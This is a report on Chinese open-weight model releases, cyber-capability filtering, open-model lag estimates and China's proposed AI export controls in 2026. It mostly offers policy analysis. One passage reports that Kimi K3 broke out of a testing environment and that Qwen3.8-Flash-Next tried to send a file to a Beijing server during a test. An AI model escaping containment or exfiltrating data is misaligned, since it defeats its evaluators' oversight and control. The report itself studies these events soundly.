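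Alibaba returned to its older practice of withholding weights with Qwen4-Max. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The contrast holds for Qwen3.8-Max but not for the Max line as a whole. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) quotes Alibaba's promise of smaller open models. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out in early December (TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Its name indicates 35 billion parameters, about 1.5% of Qwen4-Max's total.

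The November decision looks like a large Chinese company turning away from open models only when it is separated from the longer record, in which August is the exception. An observer who took a closed Max model as a sign that Beijing was closing Chinese AI would have been wrong in 2024, 2025 and early 2026.

ByteDance's closed models are easy to overlook because withholding weights doesn't make news. A survey that covered only download sites would miss them and make Chinese companies look more open than they are.

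### Models with less hacking ability

Three companies reduced the hacking ability of new flagship models in October and November 2026. Moonshot, which gave the most detail, removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and from the simulated tasks it practised on, but kept general coding skills. The Indian Express reports that the model then scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the reductions.

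If these scores are shares of tasks completed, the reductions doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The model still completed about four tasks in five and did better than K3, which anyone could already download. A hacker who switched to K3.1 Pro would therefore gain some ability, but less than without the filtering. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the figures when the company announced them.

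This result is consistent with the company's stated goal of not publishing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The limit is loose because the best closed models set the frontier, so an open model could improve a great deal and still stay below it.

Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training to defensive content. It filtered out exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Network defenders also routinely use these skills, so the filter may make the model less useful to them. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expected cyber and later biological abilities to "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

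Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max on data about finding and fixing flaws but removed data meant to improve attacks. It also added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Unlike Moonshot and Tencent, it took these steps with a model whose weights it withheld. Removing the data is less necessary when customers use a model through an API, because the company can monitor them and block suspicious ones, though some attackers would probably get past the monitoring.

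Results for K3 suggest why a developer might change the training data as well as teach the model to refuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Even safeguards that worked would be easy to remove once the weights were public.

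Filtering has limits too, because coding and hacking draw on many of the same skills. GLM-5.3 became better at hacking than Z.ai had planned. In its model card, Z.ai attributes all the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to the final stage of training, which more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting flaws. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing attack material balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't perfect.

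### Business, safety or pressure from Beijing

The companies had business and safety reasons for most of these changes, and also had reason to expect new export rules. These explanations lead to different predictions, which helps a little in choosing between them.

The companies' waits of about two weeks look more like an industry routine than a response to how dangerous each model was, although Z.ai also used its wait for safety tests. In Z.ai's tests on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks within six hours, K3 completed 70 and Qwen3.8-Max completed 26. The companies waited 14, 11 and 10 days respectively. Models that completed more tasks had longer waits, but GLM-5.3 completed five times as many tasks as Qwen3.8-Max and its wait was only four days longer.

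The tests seem to have been serious. Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3, and it had received a public warning from a competitor. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably speed up the growth of cyber threats, and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3 (DeepLearning.AI, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). OpenAI sells closed models, so Brockman also had a business interest in the argument.

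Competition with Moonshot explains the timing of Qwen3.8-Max well. Alibaba announced the model shortly after Moonshot's K3, at a tenth of the usual price and with a promise of open weights. The Decoder wrote that this was probably meant in part to disrupt Moonshot's plan to turn interest in K3 into paying customers. Alibaba may therefore have opened the Max line to counter one rival, and may have had no strong reason to do so again.

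With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba had more to lose from releasing the weights. On its own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67. Any cloud company with the weights could have offered the same savings. But customers had good alternatives. In Alibaba's charts, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one coding test and K3.1 Pro scored 75.5, and on another test K3.1 Pro led by 67.2 to 48.5. In Habibi's model, a company stays closed when it is well ahead of the best open model, but Alibaba wasn't with Qwen4-Max. Alibaba's long habit of selling Max models through its cloud better explains why it kept the model closed.

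Fear of misuse explains the closed weights less well, since Alibaba, like Moonshot and Tencent, had removed attack data. Pressure from Beijing is also a weak explanation. Beijing had proposed its export controls in October, but Tencent still published Hy4's weights on 20 November, four days after Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max. If officials had quietly told companies to stop, Tencent would probably have obeyed. Officials might have made an exception for Hy4 if they thought Qwen4-Max was much more advanced, but Qwen4-Max's mixed results make this less likely.

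The government more plausibly influenced Moonshot's decision to reduce its model's hacking skills. Ding and Anderson connect the reductions to the October proposal to ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. But Moonshot almost certainly began this work before the proposal, because it announced the reductions only about a week later and had already trained one version with the filtering and a similar one without it. The company could still have anticipated the rules, because the Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on advanced models with developers by July.

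Several incidents also gave the companies reason to do safety work on their own. K3 had broken out of a testing environment at the UK institute. In October, CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. These incidents might have made foreign customers worry about buying Chinese models, so safety work could also help sales.

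Z.ai's official reason for holding back the weights of GLM-5.4 is safety, but Xataka considers money the main motive, because the company no longer needs free downloads to become known and had already started raising prices with GLM-5.1. Z.ai has still promised to release the weights, which it had no need to do if it only wanted to sell subscriptions. The safety explanation will look stronger if Z.ai publishes them within a few weeks than if it is still selling subscriptions without them next summer.

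### How far the open models lag

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single scale. It measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing the dates when each reached a given score. The average lag was three months up to October 2025 and four months from January 2026.

Other estimates use different comparisons:

| Source of the estimate | Date | Comparison | Lag |
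|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | To October 2025 | Open and closed models on combined benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open and closed models on combined benchmarks | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Open and closed models on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open models and the frontier | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
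| Tom's Hardware | Late 2026 | Chinese models and the frontier | Up to 9 months |

The last three rows come from Tom's Hardware. Its nine-month figure is partly a projection of what could happen if American measures keep chips and the outputs of closed models away from Chinese labs.

Only the first two rows of the table use the same method, and they differ by one month, so the apparent doubling or tripling of the lag in a year may reflect differences in method. The estimate for GLM-5.3 compares only two models. GLM-5.3 is mainly a coding model with weaker general knowledge, so another open model could have done better on a broad measure and given a shorter lag.

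Changes in the tests can also make a gap look larger. In August, K3 and GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5. By the time of the Tom's Hardware article, K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. K3.1 Pro is an improved version of K3, so the 13-point drop must come from changes Artificial Analysis had made to the index in the meantime. The new tests were somewhat harder for Chinese models. American companies had also released better models, so part of the wider gap is probably real.

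The lag also depends on the skill. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 came first on a benchmark for finding software flaws, which buyers could use it to do in their own code, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, while Mythos 5 scored 78%.

The joint government test of K3 found a similar gap. One part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users of those models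 would get less help.

Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons are similar because Chinese companies made nearly all the leading open models in mid-2026. But the gap between open and closed models doesn't show how far behind ByteDance's and Alibaba's closed models were. If one of them was better than every open model, China was less far behind the United States than that gap suggests.

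In AI 2027's timeline, an open superhuman coder arrives before the leader's superhuman researcher only if open models lag the leader by less than five months. Epoch estimates an average lag of four months, which is within that limit, but its estimate for GLM-5.3 is not.

### Models that help with AI research

The scenarios are mostly about models that do most AI research, and none of the models in the release table is known to do that. Some can do parts of it, according to their developers. Late in K3's development, an early version handled most of the Moonshot team's kernel optimization, which means rewriting the small programs that run on AI chips to make them faster. Better kernels make training cheaper, so the early version was helping to develop the final one.

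Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-Max a research paper on choosing training data, without any code. Over about 125 hours, the model wrote 7,600 lines of code and ran 33 training jobs. It reproduced the paper's six main results, then tested 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a mathematics test, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026). AIME24 has 30 questions, so the improvement is slightly less than one question. Alibaba also chose which case to present and had no reason to publicize the model's failed projects.

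Z.ai reports a more systematic result on PostTrainBench, where an AI agent has to improve a small model by training it. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7. This is clear progress in about two months, but on only one of the many tasks that AI researchers do.

In the summer of 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all published the weights of these models within two weeks of launch, even though the models could do some AI research. But the research help was modest, and American companies already had stronger models. A Chinese developer would give away far more by releasing a model that could replace most of its research staff, and no company is known to have faced that decision yet.

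## What the Chinese government has done about model releases

The Chinese government left release decisions to companies through 2025 and most of 2026. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export licences for the core technology of the largest and most capable AI models, and from that day it required companies to register such exports in advance. Officials promised to license open releases automatically. If they keep that promise, the rules will barely delay a company that wants to publish its weights, but they give the state a formal opportunity to block a release.

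### Tolerance, talks and a speech

Beijing had good reasons to like the open releases. Webster notes that DeepSeek's R1 showed that China was closer to the United States in AI than most people, probably including many Chinese officials, had thought. People who build on Chinese models may also come to see China more favourably.

Webster doubts the common expectation among foreign observers that the Communist Party would stop the releases for fear that dissidents would use the models. People in China pass several identity checks to get online, the state closely watches the platforms that reach large audiences, and developers train the models to follow some political restrictions before release. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more plausible reason for a clampdown. He wrote this in August 2026, two months before the Commerce Ministry cited cyberattacks in support of its proposal.

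In July, Reuters had already reported that the ministry had led meetings with AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about restricting foreign access to their best models. According to the passages quoted in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, two of Reuters' three anonymous sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it wasn't clear when or whether they would come into force. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, a legal guide for Chinese exporters, describes the reported talks as covering tiered controls on the weights and core training data of frontier models. The October proposal also covered both.

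In July, the newsletter suggested watching for two signs of government pressure: closed releases from companies that had published their top models, and open models with government-required limits. By November there were possible examples of both. Alibaba had withheld Qwen4-Max, and Moonshot and Tencent had reduced their models' hacking abilities. But the companies had their own reasons for these decisions, so both signs were less clear than they had sounded.

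On 17 July, Xi Jinping spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He had never attended the opening before, according to 世界新聞網's *中國AI戰略 3關鍵字布局全球*. In the first of his four points, he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", which some listeners took as a Chinese commitment to open weights. But in the second he called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control.

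Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to a national AI plan from 2017, whose drafters couldn't have had large language models in mind. A 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasizing development and security equally. He therefore thinks the speech showed that the leadership wanted both and hadn't settled the balance between them. This seems right, because the October proposal also contains both.

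State media still praised a large open model that week. 人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), published on the People's Daily website on 21 July, called Kimi K3 the largest open-source model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights. Three months later, the ministry proposed to control models with 2 trillion parameters or more.

The US Commerce Department imposed limits on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June and had withdrawn them by 6 July, when 深圳市商务发展促进中心 published its Shenzhen trade bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

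### What Announcement 48 proposes

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology have revised it several times since 2001. In August 2020 they added personalised recommendation technology, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business. From then on, ByteDance needed the Chinese government's permission to transfer its recommendation algorithm to a foreign buyer.

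On 16 October 2026 the two ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. In a published series of questions and answers, the Commerce Ministry said that the revision was routine and targeted no particular country, and that it had consulted the main companies beforehand. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reproduces the full text in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

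A company can't export a prohibited technology, and it needs a licence to export a restricted one. Technologies outside the catalogue need only a routine registration of the contract. The ministries want to prohibit 14 of the 40 additions and restrict the other 26. The AI part consists of 6 prohibitions and 17 restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

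The prohibited AI technologies include those that generate and vary malicious code, agents built for defence or core government systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law. The restrictions cover AI tools for finding software flaws, agents above a set level of performance, designs for advanced chips, and the core technology of large models.

This core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for training and running the model more efficiently. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) explains that the restriction applies if a model meets any one of three tests:

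- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a "global leading level", which a note defines as the global top ten.

No released Chinese model was known to meet the computing test when ChinaTalk checked on 20 October. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the test's threshold. If that figure doubled every year, a Chinese model would reach the threshold in a little over two years.

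The size test applies sooner because of how Chinese companies build their models. They often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any one piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, but its name indicates that only 95 billion are active at a time. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If Alibaba had trained this model on 35 trillion tokens, the total would be

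6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The token count is only an illustration, but the same model would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. It is already well above the size threshold. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 from the search company Baidu, and two entries for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. A company could also avoid the rule by building a model slightly below the size threshold.

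The ranking test could cover many smaller models, because a model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name an official ranking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is far below the size threshold, but its third place on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026 would probably have qualified it.

This test is hard to apply to open releases because independent evaluators usually rank a model after its launch. A company that publishes the weights at launch can't be sure whether it needs a licence, so applying is the safe choice if it expects the model to do well on even one measure.

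### Whether "important data" is a separate condition

Press reports disagreed about how the thresholds work. A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times said the restriction covers models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the global top ten. The Associated Press, in an article carried by Boston 25 News, reported the size and capability conditions without the requirement that models be trained on such data.

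China's internet regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. If Bloomberg's version is right, Moonshot could train a 5-trillion-parameter model on ordinary web text and export the weights without a licence, but it would need one if the Associated Press version is right.

The exclusions in the draft support the Associated Press version. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats training on important data as a separate ground for restriction, with two exclusions. The first covers data that the public can lawfully obtain. The second covers models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the data used, if it hasn't substantially improved research in the field concerned, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model doesn't reproduce the data. If officials measured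 that share in tokens, the limit for a model trained on 35 trillion tokens would be 35 billion.

The firm notes that a model covered by one of these exclusions may still need a licence because of its size, computing power or capability. This implies that the restriction does not require both important data and a high threshold, because a model that did not meet the data condition would then not be restricted at all. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV also wrote that the restriction on important data applies whatever the model's size.

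The data condition therefore extends the controls to models that are neither large nor highly ranked. A small model for managing power grids could need a licence if its developer trained it on sensitive details of China's grid, even if the data never left the country.

### How the rules would apply to particular models

The table applies the draft to several cases. It assumes that the final catalogue keeps the draft's terms and, except in the last row, that the developer used no core or important data.

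| Case | Test the model meets | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's published weights | 2.8 trillion parameters | Outside the controls, because they are already public |
| Kimi K3's unpublished training code, sold abroad | 2.8 trillion parameters | Licence |
| A future 5-trillion-parameter model, weights published | Size | Automatic licence |
| The same model, weights sold to one foreign company | Size | Licence |
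| A 750-billion-parameter model in a global top ten, weights published | Ranking | Automatic licence |
| A restricted model that foreigners use through an API on servers in China | Any | Outside the controls |
| A restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Any | Export, but an automatic licence is possible |
| A model trained on core data, weights published | Core data | Prohibited |

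The cases differ mainly in what leaves China. The ministry checks whether restricted technology moves to another country. API access doesn't send the model's weights abroad, so the model's size and ranking don't matter. Alibaba can therefore sell access to Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, without an export licence for the model.

But an API gives a company this freedom only while the model's weights stay in China. If the company moves them to a datacentre abroad to give customers faster answers, it exports the technology, even if it owns the datacentre. The ministry considers this relatively low-risk and would allow automatic licensing.

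Hosting a model on a foreign company's cloud is a harder case. Z.ai, for example, offers models through Amazon Web Services. Amazon could download public weights like anyone else, but Z.ai would probably need an ordinary licence to put a closed, restricted model on Amazon's servers. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, warned that the new requirements could delay or prevent such partnerships even for open-weight models.

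The exclusion for public technology covers only what a company has released. Moonshot has published K3's weights but not everything it used to make them, so it could still need a licence for the rest.

### Publishing weights under an automatic licence

The ministry promises automatic licences and similar procedures for several kinds of AI export. These include open-source releases, computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, chip production in foreign factories, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The ministry says companies will "basically" be able to export as soon as they file. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* gives the official message in English, that exports could "proceed upon registration".

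Colville thinks it is still unclear what this means in practice. The ministry doesn't explain whether officials could pause a filing to ask questions, or what would happen if a model were unusually good at hacking. The word "basically" also leaves some room for exceptions.

Even so, the rules are surprisingly lenient toward open release. A company that wanted to sell the weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model to one foreign manufacturer would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. It would need only an automatic licence to publish the weights for everyone, including that manufacturer. Once published, the weights would be in the public domain and outside the controls. A government that mainly wanted to keep Chinese models away from foreign laboratories would be unlikely to design the rules this way.

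Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in 2026 and which had 29 member countries by that summer, have been promised faster licences. Faster licences matter little when a Chinese company publishes a model, since non-members get it too. They would mainly help members get technology that Chinese companies keep private, such as training methods.

Automatic licensing wouldn't help with a prohibited technology, because no licence exists for it, and this matters for models that can write malicious code. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the prohibitions on AI-assisted attacks apply to uses against sensitive systems such as critical infrastructure, defence and government. A general coding model probably isn't designed for such attacks, even if a hacker could use it for them. But the boundary isn't obvious, and a company could reduce its legal risk by removing attack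 material from the training data.

### Registration and the first two companies

The licensing rules cannot take effect until the revised catalogue is final, but the registration requirement began on 16 October. It lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force and covers exports already under way. A company has to register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other situations. ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision with an interim requirement like this, and thinks Beijing is collecting information to decide what to license.

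The list doesn't name open release, but such a release may count as licensing technology for use abroad, since foreign users download the weights under the developer's licence. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases and to code shared within a corporate group.

經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the information companies must provide, including the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value of the export. An open release doesn't fit this form well, because a company that posts weights on a public site doesn't know who will download them or why. But the ministry does learn that a release is coming. Officials could then test the model or pressure the developer while the weights were still private, since neither would be useful after publication.

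On 22 October the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian reported the earliest known registrations, writing that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed the process smoothly. Stan reports this as clearance to take their models abroad. The Chinese wording, quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, is narrower: the two companies had registered, and had completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. It doesn't mention an export licence, and the new licensing requirement wasn't yet in force. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment, so the claim rests on Yuyuan Tantian alone.

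If it is correct, registration took the two companies six days at most. It also suggests that DeepSeek thought the draft might cover its technology, although ChinaTalk found no DeepSeek model above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek may have been concerned about the ranking test, or it may just have been careful. A lesser-known company with a riskier model might have to wait longer for registration, because officials had a strong interest in registering two famous companies quickly while foreign customers were worried about the proposal.

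### The Manus sale

In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent startup that had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, then led a security review that reversed it.

Announcement 48 would give officials a simpler way to intervene in such a case. A company now has to register if a listed technology comes under foreign ownership or control. Once the catalogue is final, a similar sale would need an export licence, and Beijing could still regulate the company if it moved to Singapore.

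Opposing the sale of Manus to Meta is different from restricting open models, although both concern Chinese AI technology going abroad. The sale would have given Meta a company, its engineers and its future products, all of which Meta could have kept from everyone else. A published model gives Meta only a copy, and its competitors, including the Chinese ones, can use the model too. Beijing can consistently oppose the sale and allow publication, and its conduct in 2026 suggests that it did both.

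### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November, and open releases continued afterwards with Tencent's Hy4 and Alibaba's small Qwen4 model. Both have fewer than 2 trillion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how officials would treat the largest models. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is better evidence because it is well above that size and Moonshot launched it eight days after registration began, promising open weights.

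In a new five-year plan for trade in services, the Commerce Ministry and seven other government bodies encourage companies to sell cloud computing and large-model services abroad, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》服務貿易發展「十五五」規劃發布*, from late November. They also encourage AI companies to work with hardware makers and computing providers on packages for foreign customers, as long as the companies prevent technology from leaking abroad. This fits the distinction in Announcement 48 between selling access to a model and handing over the technology. The plan doesn't tell companies to stop publishing weights, but a company that earned most of its foreign income from such services would have less reason to publish them.

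### A first step toward closure, or limited control

The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that Beijing is still allowing open model releases while making clear that it can stop them. The draft supports the first half of this claim, since officials chose to include open releases in the list of automatic licences and to exclude public technology from the thresholds. State media also quickly publicised two companies that had registered without trouble.

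There are also reasons to expect tighter control later. Fixed thresholds cover more models as models get larger. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects the next releases from several other companies to pass 2 trillion. Within a year or two, most Chinese flagships could need a licence. If the ministry then became worried about open models, it wouldn't need a new system, because companies would already be filing. It would only have to stop approving open models automatically.

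Uncertainty could also reduce openness even if no licence is refused. A company might delay releasing its weights until a lawyer had checked the ranking test, or offer only an API because that requires no licence. But ChinaTalk points out that companies also have a reason to publish large models quickly, before the final rules apply.

As drafted, the rules fit limited control better than closure. They are better evidence of what Beijing wanted in October 2026 than of what it will want later, because it could use the same licensing system for either purpose. The evidence for closure would be stronger if officials held back the weights of a model that met one of the thresholds and that its developer wanted to publish. Qwen4-Max isn't a good example, because Alibaba had usually kept its Max models closed. GLM-5.4 could become one if Z.ai never publishes the weights it has promised, but outsiders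 would still need some evidence that the government was responsible.

### The stated reason and the scenarios' trigger

The ministry's main stated reason for the AI controls is to prevent misuse. It warned that AI systems able to generate and alter malicious code could help attackers reach critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, especially if "non-state actors or malicious entities" got hold of the AI. It also wants AI to stay under human control.

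This is close to Alexander's prediction that fear of hacking would lead to pressure on open models. It also resembles CFG's "Diplomacy" and "Plateau" scenarios, in which China accepts limits on open models because of dangerous incidents. In Dean's supplement to AI 2027, China has reason to stop sharing when its algorithms reach the frontier and it worries that sharing would help the United States. In CFG's arms race scenario, Chinese companies stop publishing after a secret American project leads them to form a consortium.

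Fear of misuse explains the prohibitions on attack tools well, but it explains the thresholds on large models poorly. A model with 2 trillion parameters and no hacking skill would need a licence. The ministry would also license publication automatically, even though publication makes a model easier for criminals to get than any other kind of export. Officials who mainly feared hackers would have more reason to worry about a free download than about a sale to a single foreign manufacturer.

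The large-model thresholds make most sense as a way to control private transfers, such as the sale of unpublished code or of a whole company like Manus. Fear of helping American laboratories doesn't explain them either, because OpenAI can download published weights as easily as anyone else. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models and chip designs mainly protect intellectual property, while those on cyber tools and training data mainly protect state security. The rest of the list also fits an intellectual property motive. It covers solar panel technology, which has little to do with cyberattacks, and Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that Beijing had targeted industries in which China has a growing advantage.

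The trigger in Dean's account had not yet occurred, because the best Chinese open models were still several months behind the frontier. By his argument, China still gained more from sharing than it lost, so he would have expected the promise of automatic licences.

The ranking test would still matter if a Chinese company caught up with the frontier. Its model would be in the global top ten whatever its size, so the company would need a licence to publish the weights. If the model could automate AI research, officials would have to decide whether to approve its release as automatically as they approve others.

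## Whether China has merged its laboratories and computing power

By early December 2026, there was no public evidence that China had merged its AI laboratories or gathered most of its computing power at one site. Chinese AI companies were still competing and raising private money. The closest match to AI 2027 was that some researchers needed official permission to travel abroad.

A merger like the one in AI 2027 should leave four signs: laboratories combine, companies have to share their research, computing power is concentrated at one site, and researchers move into guarded facilities or lose the freedom to travel.

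### Companies that still compete

In October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, with backing from Tencent, according to Peng's (2026) digest of press reports, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. Tencent makes its own models, so the deal links two of the six main developers. Tencent still launched a competing model, Hy4, a month later, which is some evidence against seeing the deal as a first step toward a merger. Investors would also be reluctant to put $12 billion into a laboratory they expected the state to absorb.

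Other companies were looking for private money too. Semafor's June article *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that Z.ai planned to fund its AGI research through a domestic stock-market listing. Peng reports that the video company Kuaishou had chosen banks to list its AI business, Kling, for more than $1 billion, and that a former core engineer on Tencent's models was raising money for his own startup. The same month, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three big companies from other parts of the tech industry had begun building their own language models. New laboratories were still appearing, whereas a merger should reduce the number of independent ones.

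The Chinese state invests heavily in AI. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) mentions an $8.2 billion national fund for AI startups, and Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* counts hundreds of billions of yuan in state commitments to AI ventures. This money gives officials influence, but they spread it over many companies. DeepSeek's funding round alone would be larger than the $8.2 billion fund, and RAND attributes most of the industry's growth to private companies.

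In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian reaches a similar conclusion using more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 from the government's registry of AI models. The registry shows that private companies made most of the public models. Companies have to register models they offer to the public, so the registry would not include a secret state model.

### Compulsory sharing of research

Chinese developers already learn a lot from one another because they publish so many model weights. This makes compulsory sharing less useful to the government than it would be in the United States. Developers learned a little less from one another after Alibaba and Z.ai withheld the weights of their newest flagship models in November 2026.

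Companies share less of their data. Qian notes that they have little incentive to exchange it and that platforms such as WeChat are closed to outside crawlers. A government that wanted to pool research could start by ordering companies to share this data. It could do so privately, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it hasn't.

### Researchers who need permission to travel

China tightened its travel limits in several steps. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. In May 2026 a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad. Officials chose them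 for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority.

In mid-September China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Two weeks later, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave the country.

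These reports rely on anonymous sources, and it isn't clear how many people the limits cover. If the reports are accurate, the state keeps a list of the people it considers most important to AI, and it would need such a list to assemble a national team. But the people on it still work for their own companies. None of the reports describes guarded housing or a shared workplace, both of which AI 2027 eventually expects. Beijing also has a simpler reason for the limits, which is to stop people and technology from leaving, as nearly happened when Meta tried to buy Manus.

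### China's share of computing power

AI 2027 puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at 12% in mid-2026. The table compares this with estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Europe 2031.

| Source | Period | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled or rented ones | Just over 5% |
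| Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 to October 2026 | Chips that ended up in China, including those made there | About 10% |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | Chips owned, measured by power consumption | About 11% |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, and chips rented abroad | About 14% |

ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100 equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide. Its 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9–24% of the world total.

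Smuggling explains much of the difference between the estimates. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Including the median number of smuggled chips raises the lowest share in the table from 5% to about 8%, and including the highest number raises it to 13%. AI 2027 counted smuggled chips but not rented ones, so its forecast of 12% was good, though perhaps slightly high.

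A country's share of computing power doesn't show who controls the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its figure for China covers chips sold to companies based there and does not mean that the government owns them.

### One site or many

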